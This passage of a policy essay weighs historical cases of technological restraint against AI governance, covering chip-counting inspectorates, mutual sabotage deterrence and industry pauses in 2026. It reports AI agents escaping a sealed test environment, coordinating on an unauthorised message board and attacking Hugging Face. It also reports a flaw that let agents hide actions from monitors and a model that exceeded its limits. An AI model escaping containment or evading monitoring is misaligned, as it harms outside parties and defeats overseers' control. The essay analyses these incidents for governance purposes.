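| Mirror bacteria | Small so far | A few laboratories | Mirror molecules without the organism | Hard | None | Too early to tell |

Restraint seems to have worked best when it required giving up little and when others could see who was breaking the limits. Every case had a substitute of some kind, and the successes differ from the failures in how good that substitute was for the people who had to switch. DuPont could make money from replacements for CFCs, but the substitute for geoengineering is cutting emissions, which is a much more expensive way to cool the planet.

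Visible harm doesn't distinguish the technologies that were restrained from those that weren't, either. Scientists kept to their pause on recombinant DNA research although nobody had been hurt, and the Soviet Union broke its promise not to develop biological weapons although Japan's use of them had shown the harm they could do. Harm may matter more when restraint is expensive, as when Italy and Germany abandoned nuclear power after accidents in other countries.

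The link with verification looks more convincing, but the evidence for it is still weak. Mirror bacteria have no outcome yet, which leaves seven cases. Three are hard to verify, and those three include the two most serious breaches, by the Soviet Union and He Jiankui. If verification made no difference, both breaches would still fall among the hard cases by chance one time in seven. If we count the illegal CFC-11 as a third breach, the chance that at least two of the three would fall there is 37%. Testing five possible conditions on seven cases will also probably turn up one that seems to fit. The better reason to believe that verification matters is that we understand how it would change people's incentives.

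In most of these cases, no rival stood to gain from an actor's restraint. Italy didn't become less secure because France built reactors. A biologist who waited seven months might have lost a prize, but the wait didn't put a country at risk. In the earlier games, an actor in this position loses little by holding back alone, so it doesn't need much trust in others. Restraint failed worst with biological weapons, the case here that comes closest to an arms race. The ozone treaty used trade measures and money to deal with countries that might profit while others held back. It is probably the best precedent here for solving a collective action problem, though it required only a small sacrifice.

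### The cases nobody counts

We can't use these cases to estimate how often people resist a tempting technology. AI Impacts was looking for examples of restraint, and found them by brainstorming, asking people and searching what others had written. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, from airships to religious dietary rules. There is no matching list of tempting technologies that people did pursue, and it isn't obvious what such a list should include.

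In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while technologies that nobody built are largely forgotten. His examples include radiological weapons that spread "death dust" and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He adds that people who hear of an abandoned project often assume it would never have worked. They also assume that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could work.

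Suppose people have been tempted by 100 dangerous technologies and resisted 30 of them. If historians remember 80% of the technologies that people pursued but only 20% of those they gave up, they will know of 56 and 6, and conclude that people resist about 10% of the time instead of 30%. A researcher who looks for restraint might have the opposite bias and find 80% of the technologies people gave up but only 20% of those they pursued. That would be 24 and 14, which suggests that people resist 63% of the time.

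Secret violations make the count even less reliable. In 1978 a researcher would probably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because its violation was still secret. If a quarter of the 24 apparent successes involved a secret violation, the share of successes falls from 63% to 47%. The list is least reliable where restraint is hard to verify, and those are the cases that pessimists worry about most.

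### Restraint by accident or mistake

People sometimes forgo a useful technology for reasons unrelated to caution. According to Maas, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars sold as well as petrol ones in America in the 1900s, then declined partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. The Soviet Union never built its planned early version of the internet because a committee cancelled the project. These examples show that people don't always build a useful technology as soon as it is possible, but they don't show that people can stop one on purpose.

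Other restraint was deliberate and did harm. If the German estimate is right, closing half the country's reactors cost about 17 times as much each year as the country gained, even before counting the 1,100 deaths. AI Impacts thinks that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Cases like this are evidence that a frightened public can stop a profitable technology, which pessimists doubt, but also that it may target the wrong part of the problem. After an AI accident, voters might demand a ban on whichever product was in the news and leave more dangerous research alone.

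## How AI differs from earlier dangerous technologies

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons weakens the historical comparison only if the feature that AI lacks helped to produce restraint in the past. One such feature is physical bulk, which makes centrifuges easier for inspectors to find than software.

Nuclear specialists published two such critiques in September 2026. In Foreign Affairs, Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche accept that AI and nuclear technology are both powerful, hard to control and useful for good or ill. But they think that people credit the nuclear system with successes that are still disputed, and overlook differences that make AI harder to govern. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks), asks who decides to release AI systems and how well anyone can contain them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework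 for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nonproliferation model outright.

The answers in this table are rough judgements.

| Feature | Did it help produce restraint? | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments own the technology | With nuclear weapons, but CFC makers were private | Mostly not |
| It has few peaceful uses | Yes, because giving it up cost little | No |
| It needs a scarce ingredient | Yes, a great deal | Partly (advanced chips) |
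| The finished product is hard to copy | Yes | No |
| It changes slowly | Yes, because rules stayed relevant | No |
| There is a clear line not to cross | Yes | Not yet |
| A disaster has shown the danger | Sometimes | Not on a large scale |
| It does nothing unless people use it | Yes | Less and less |
| Few actors can make it | Yes | Yes, for the most advanced systems |
| Making it endangers the maker | Rarely tested | Disputed |

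### Companies and their customers

Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). Panda and LaRoche think this makes restraint harder, because companies have strong commercial motives and develop the technology faster than governments can regulate it.

Gibbons worries more about accountability. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, which already makes many Americans uneasy. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse illegal orders. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, answer mainly to investors when they decide whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people.

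Private ownership hasn't always prevented restraint, however. Governments phased out CFCs even though private companies made them, while state ownership made it easier for the Soviet Union to hide its biological weapons. A government can also pass laws that bind its own companies but not a rival country. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic law can't end a race between countries, but a government that can't restrain its own companies has little to offer a rival in negotiations.

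Wide commercial use is probably the bigger obstacle. The American military calls keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control "surety". Gibbons points out that AI companies make money by doing almost the opposite, putting their products in front of as many people as possible. A country that gave up AI would also lose a great deal economically, whereas countries that gave up the bomb lost almost nothing.

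But few people propose giving up AI altogether, and limiting only the most advanced systems would mean giving up much less. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that open models, which anyone can download, may be good enough for most businesses even if they trail the leaders. The article presents this as a reason nonproliferation would fail. If open models are good enough, customers would also lose little if the leading companies stopped building more powerful systems for a while, because those customers would already have a decent substitute. The companies themselves would lose more, because investors have paid for the growth they expect.

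### Whether the atom had a clear civilian side

Klyman and Piliero say that "hard lines" separate peaceful nuclear technology from military uses. They say that making bomb-grade uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel have no peaceful purpose, so an inspector who finds either knows it is for weapons. AI has no such line, because a system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

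They overstate how clear the line was between civilian and military nuclear technology. France extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel for power stations, and some research reactors run on bomb-grade uranium. Enriching uranium for power stations also takes about three-quarters of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb, by the industry's standard measure. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope for every atom of the useful one. Reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment contains about 21, and bomb-grade uranium at 90% has roughly one unwanted atom for every nine useful ones. The plutonium in India's first bomb came from a supposedly peaceful reactor.

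Nuclear inspectors have to guess at a government's intentions, but they can measure how much nuclear material a country has and how close it is to bomb grade. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a general-purpose AI system is to being dangerous.

### Copies and chips

People can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, according to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a summary of the Foreign Affairs essay. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a system learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over an office connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. Klyman and Piliero add that further training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

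Nuclear secrets also leaked, as A. Q. Khan's career shows, but anyone who stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium and a factory. A stolen AI model is already a finished product, and the thief needs only enough chips to run it. This makes a release or theft very hard to reverse, but it doesn't make it harder for developers to agree not to build a system.

Building the most advanced AI systems still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. When there are fewer developers, each needs less confidence in each rival. In the earlier example, a company with five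 independent rivals had to be 87% sure of each to be 50% sure of them all, but with two rivals it would have to be only 71% sure of each.

AI Frontiers denies that controlling chips can limit AI the way controlling uranium limited nuclear weapons. Smugglers have reportedly got large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better methods can produce the same results with less computing. These are good objections to a permanent export ban, which also tries to keep a rival behind, a position the Soviet Union refused to accept in 1946. They are weaker against a limit that both sides accept, under which China could have advanced chips as long as others could count them. Counting is easier while there are only a few factories to watch, so if AI Frontiers is right that this concentration is temporary, that is a reason to start early.

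### Pace, thresholds and the missing Hiroshima

America, Britain and the Soviet Union spent five years negotiating the test ban of 1963, but nuclear explosions changed little in that time. AI negotiations that long might produce precise rules for systems no longer in use. Klyman and Piliero suggest regulating behaviour instead. The American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement restricts dangerous manoeuvres by warships, so new ship designs don't make it obsolete. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to warn each other about accidents or very large training runs. This is sensible, but warning others about a training run requires much less sacrifice than stopping it.

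It is also unclear at what point an agreement should require developers to stop. AI Frontiers argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. This gradual improvement provides no natural limit like Schelling's "none". It may also mean there is no known danger point, and in the experiments described earlier, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger began.

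Gradual improvement can make cooperation easier. If a country that is slightly behind loses only slightly, it has less to fear from holding back while a rival races. But AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, in which case coming second could be very bad. A writer who dismisses the race because progress is gradual can't easily also dismiss a limit on the grounds that the first to build superintelligence would win everything.

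Panda and LaRoche emphasize that AI has had no Hiroshima. They think the recent escapes from test environments are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to sustain political pressure for years. AI may never cause a single shocking disaster. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* compares the dangers of AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear attack, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking helped make the arms race dangerous.

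The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima may matter less than some critics suppose. The IAEA began work 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after it. The bombing also gave other governments a reason to build nuclear weapons by showing that they worked. It probably did more to stop people from using the weapons than to stop governments from building them, and most proposals for governing AI are about building it. Biologists, meanwhile, paused their experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had been hurt.

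### A danger to its own maker

Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. She contrasts warheads, which don't try to leave their bunkers, with AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 in an environment that was meant to be sealed. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task.

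Past agreements relied on the fact that the technology couldn't act on its own. Deterrence and inspections had to influence only people, and a government that promised not to launch its missiles could generally keep that promise. An AI company can sincerely promise that its system won't attack anybody and still be wrong, because the system may act in ways the company didn't intend.

The same fact may give rivals a reason to cooperate. Each superpower thought its own bombs made it safer, but an AI system that escapes control could harm the company or country that built it. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, mutual restraint pays 3 and racing alone pays 4. Suppose a lone racer also has a probability *x* of causing a disaster that leaves it with −10. Racing alone then pays, on average,

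$$4(1-x) - 10x = 4 - 14x,$$

which is less than 3 once *x* exceeds about 7%. Above that level, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

This argument works only if leaders believe in the danger and expect to suffer from it themselves. Kluth quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he sees losing the race as the main risk. The argument also works better for loss of control than for misuse. If criminals use a released model to attack hospitals, the patients suffer more than the developer, whose incentives resemble those of a factory owner whose pollution harms other people.

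Historical comparisons can affect what leaders believe. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons recalls that Albert Einstein said his biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The German project was in fact far behind. A government that sees AI as another Manhattan Project may also overestimate how close its rival is, and pay too little attention to the danger from its own laboratories.

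### An inspectorate for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. Panda and LaRoche also describe a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only countries with adequate domestic regulation could own powerful chips.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that proposals like these often confuse two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civilian programme to weapons, whereas arms-control inspectors check that rivals are keeping to agreed limits. An agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore suit countries that had agreed to do without the most advanced AI. It would do much less about a race between the United States and China, because they would be in the position of the five recognised nuclear powers, whose arsenals the IAEA doesn't limit.

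Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can measure nuclear material. Their reference amounts, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They can't rely on measurement alone, so they also use cameras and seals. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

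An AI inspectorate would probably count chips. A simple version might work like this:

1. Manufacturers report every advanced chip they sell, and the inspectorate keeps a register.
2. Owners declare where their chips are, and inspectors visit to check.
3. Governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a system.
4. Inspectors examine records from the chips to see whether anyone has exceeded the limit.

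A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so breaking the limit in that time would take around 290,000 chips. A data centre of that size uses several hundred megawatts of electricity and would be hard to hide.

A patient cheat would need fewer chips. If the world had 10 million of them and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 100,000 could exceed the limit in about 290 days. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years 32,000 chips could produce in 100 days what once took 290,000 chips. The inspectorate would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would affect more legitimate users. The IAEA has a much easier task, because physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs.

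Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how Americans spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. Computers are harder to check because the same machines can do permitted and forbidden work. Counting chips also wouldn't reveal stolen copies of a model, or whether a permitted system was likely to escape its owner's control. Inspectors would have to test the system itself, and it might behave differently during a test.

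Companies and governments won't want foreign inspectors reading their code. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that could help by letting one party prove it ran a particular program on its private data without revealing the data. Nuclear inspectors had nothing quite like this. But such a proof covers only the computers a country has declared, so it can't rule out a hidden data centre. Inspections of declared sites missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme for the same reason.

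Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks that with preparation, checking AI training that relies on thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable as the nuclear problems inspectors have solved. That preparation would include secure ways to examine chips and a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly when they chose to.

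Sources disagree about whether technology is the main obstacle to verification. The Center for Humane Technology credits nuclear nonproliferation largely to new verification tools, while Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. The talks before the 1963 test ban give some support to both views. Better instruments for detecting underground explosions might have made inspections unnecessary, but governments that wanted a complete ban badly enough could also have compromised on a number between three and seven inspections.

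Panda and LaRoche add that countries often stopped short of getting the bomb for reasons other than inspections. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure, Switzerland decided that a bomb cost too much, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. Copying the IAEA would reproduce none of these causes. Verification tools also vary greatly in strength, as *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) points out, so support for "an IAEA for AI" could mean support for anything from voluntary declarations to inspectors who can enter any building they suspect.

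AI Frontiers favors copying bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That makes sense for most AI products, but it may not work for AI that offers a decisive advantage over a rival. Airlines generally gain from following common safety rules and don't have to give up such an advantage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Another proposal relies on deterrence and needs no inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this would deter any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

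A rival might first sabotage an AI project secretly, then attack its computers openly, and bomb its data centres only as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that this scheme would have the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it has to stop a project before it succeeds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, so everyone knows when to respond. An AI project has no such moment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that MAIM depends on a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence. Rivals who set the line too low would be threatening ordinary commercial research, while those who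 set it too high might act too late.

The penalty is also much smaller. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth *W* to a state, a sabotaged one costs it *L*, and holding back is worth 0. If its rival would stop the bid with probability *q*, the threat deters only when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

If success is worth 10 and failure means losing cities valued at 1,000, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attempt, which is close to Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons. If failure instead means losing some data centres valued at 1, the rival has to be about 91% likely to stop the bid. To do that, it must notice the project in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that it does all three is only 51%. The threat of a wider war would raise the loss from failure, but peace would then depend on the kind of danger that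 MAIM's milder steps are supposed to avoid.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks will be left, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, however, argues more hopefully that governments can deliberately make each side's projects easier for the other to see and disrupt. Each side would then have to leave its most valuable computers exposed to a rival. The superpowers accepted similar exposure in 1972, when they limited their missile defences, but both could already count on surviving long enough to retaliate.

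Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that any superpower would act if a rival were turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so governments should adopt measures that make those threats more stable. On this view, the critics have mostly listed problems to fix.

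The reply is strongest if the prediction about superpowers is right. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* usefully splits the argument into separate claims, since rivals might fear a superintelligence project and still not dare to attack it. The nuclear record suggests this is possible, because governments have used force against the nuclear programmes of weaker countries but so far not against those of great powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran. But the United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb in the 1940s, when only the Americans had one, and in the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it.

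Force didn't always work against weaker countries either. After Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its weapons work into the secret programme that inspectors later missed. A country that lost a data centre to an attack might likewise move its AI work to smaller, better-hidden sites, where it would be harder to stop.

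## How companies and governments have responded to AI risk so far

Forecasters who compare AI with bombs, chemicals or bacteria have to assume that it resembles them in some way that matters. How companies and governments have treated AI so far is more direct evidence, because it involves the same technology and the same rivals. Forecasters who use it still have to assume that people will behave in much the same way when more is at stake, and a company that accepts a six-week delay might refuse a two-year one.

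People who read history differently expect different responses to AI risk. To support their view, modest optimists such as Grace need at least one case in which somebody with close rivals gave up something valuable because of the danger. Those who think fear makes rivals cooperate would expect a bad scare to produce some rules. Pessimists would expect leaders to warn of danger while they race to build AI, and governments to impose no binding rules until after a disaster. Statements are much weaker evidence than voluntary actions because talking is easier than acting, and voluntary actions are much weaker evidence than enforceable rules because a company can reverse them whenever it likes.

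### What the companies have said

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the signers asked people to prepare for a possible slowdown but didn't ask anyone to start one.

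In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about how stronger ones might go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

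He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test. The first objection is fair, but the second is less reassuring because the agents attacked a real company that had nothing to do with the test.

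Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
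3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

This is a sensible plan for an assurance game. Evaluators let each company see whether the others are holding back, which makes it safer to hold back too. The plan works less well with China, because Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

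The New Indian Express says it is contradictory to ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while the country behind uses the time to catch up. It says the country behind stops racing in that model when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that having fewer chips doesn't have this effect. Beijing reacted much as Moscow had to the Baruch Plan. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling the essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Falcucci's letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, recommends talking less about China as a threat and more about what both sides stand to lose.

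Verification is another difficulty. Amodei offers the SALT negotiations as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a better AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

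Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg did not, and according to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

These endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Companies would favor a general slowdown in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would gain by breaking it.

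### Whether the motive matters

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect its position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies that can't afford to comply.

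Il Foglio explains that a company puts itself at a disadvantage when it alone adopts a limit, but the same limit can become an advantage if the state extends it to everybody, because a rich company can bear the cost more easily than its rivals.

The critics' argument is plausible, but asking for regulation doesn't show a company's motive. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask the government to bind its rivals, since otherwise they could overtake it. DuPont had a commercial reason to support limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. The critics' argument is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about who writes the rules than to reject regulation.

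### What the companies have done

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. We would expect this from a company in an assurance game that doubts its rivals, but also from one in a prisoner's dilemma that has realized what it might lose by keeping its promise.

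OpenAI slowed its AI training after the breach. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause covered one kind of training and lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" on its own scale for cyber risk. It restricted the model's most dangerous abilities.

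Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. It released one new model on 1 September and another, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. This didn't break his promise, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, but it suggests that a company could endorse pacing without giving up much.

On 20 September another OpenAI model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and the company paused its most advanced training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The public learned this only on 23 October. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they found several previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet.

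Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

It is hard to say how much of this was restraint. AI Impacts counts a case as resisted temptation only if someone holds back because of the harm to others. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back, since agents that attack strangers can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, and a model that exceeds its limits is a worse product. A company can act responsibly by pausing to fix a dangerous fault while still planning to return to full speed afterwards.

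### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. The company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that no incident had prompted the delay. One reader of that post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

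Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies usually trail one another by only a few months. He puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. The delay could erase half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, or between 12% and 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic would therefore lose about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in 12 weeks at the earlier pace.

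These figures probably overstate the sacrifice, since the company can keep improving and selling its existing models and also benefits from better protection against theft. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, as WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, so the announcement can't have been meant to raise the offering price. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how investors view a delay. But if a company expects them to reward one, it can accept a delay with less trust in its rivals.

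The delay is still a case of a company with close competitors holding back without an accident to force it. That meets most of Grace's standard, on a small scale. Amodei rejects anything much larger because he considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. His answer would show whether he opposes a pause because of rivals. If he would refuse even then, no amount of trust or inspection would produce a pause.

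### Who checks

Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic and OpenAI under the companies' voluntary promises. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

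Mowshowitz says neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that required reports will reveal much about a company that doesn't want to cooperate. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping its own separate one.

The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Family ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its reports have embarrassed the companies. The payment to Accenture is a more serious concern, because an evaluator that depends on a company's fees could lose money by finding too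 many problems. In Törbel, by contrast, the official who caught a cheat kept half the fine.

### What governments have done

Donald Trump refused to slow AI development, and within three days of Amodei's first essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Voters seem more worried. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. But people who think AI is moving too fast may not vote on the issue or agree on what to do about it.

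On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

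A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. The United States wrote "by November" where China wrote "in November", and only the United States called the subject superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026) also reported the November deadline in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

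On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen around 18 November, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. It is unclear whether they did. Amodei still cited the September announcement when he praised the hotline on 30 November.

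Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that make general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027.

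These laws can impose penalties, but none of them limits how fast companies may improve their models. According to The National Law Review, a law that came into force on 27 July also postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Whether action followed harm

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the claim that people act only after visible harm. It was alarming and public, but nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The last column shows the number of weeks after 13 July, when the attack ended.

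| Response | Kind | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Statement | About 2 |
| OpenAI announces its first pause | Voluntary, soon ended | 5 |
| Amodei's first essay | Statement and one voluntary commitment | 9 |
| OpenAI's second pause | Voluntary, ended after 11 days | 10 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to talk and warn | 11 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | 11 |
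| Anthropic announces its delay | Voluntary, until at least January | 20 |

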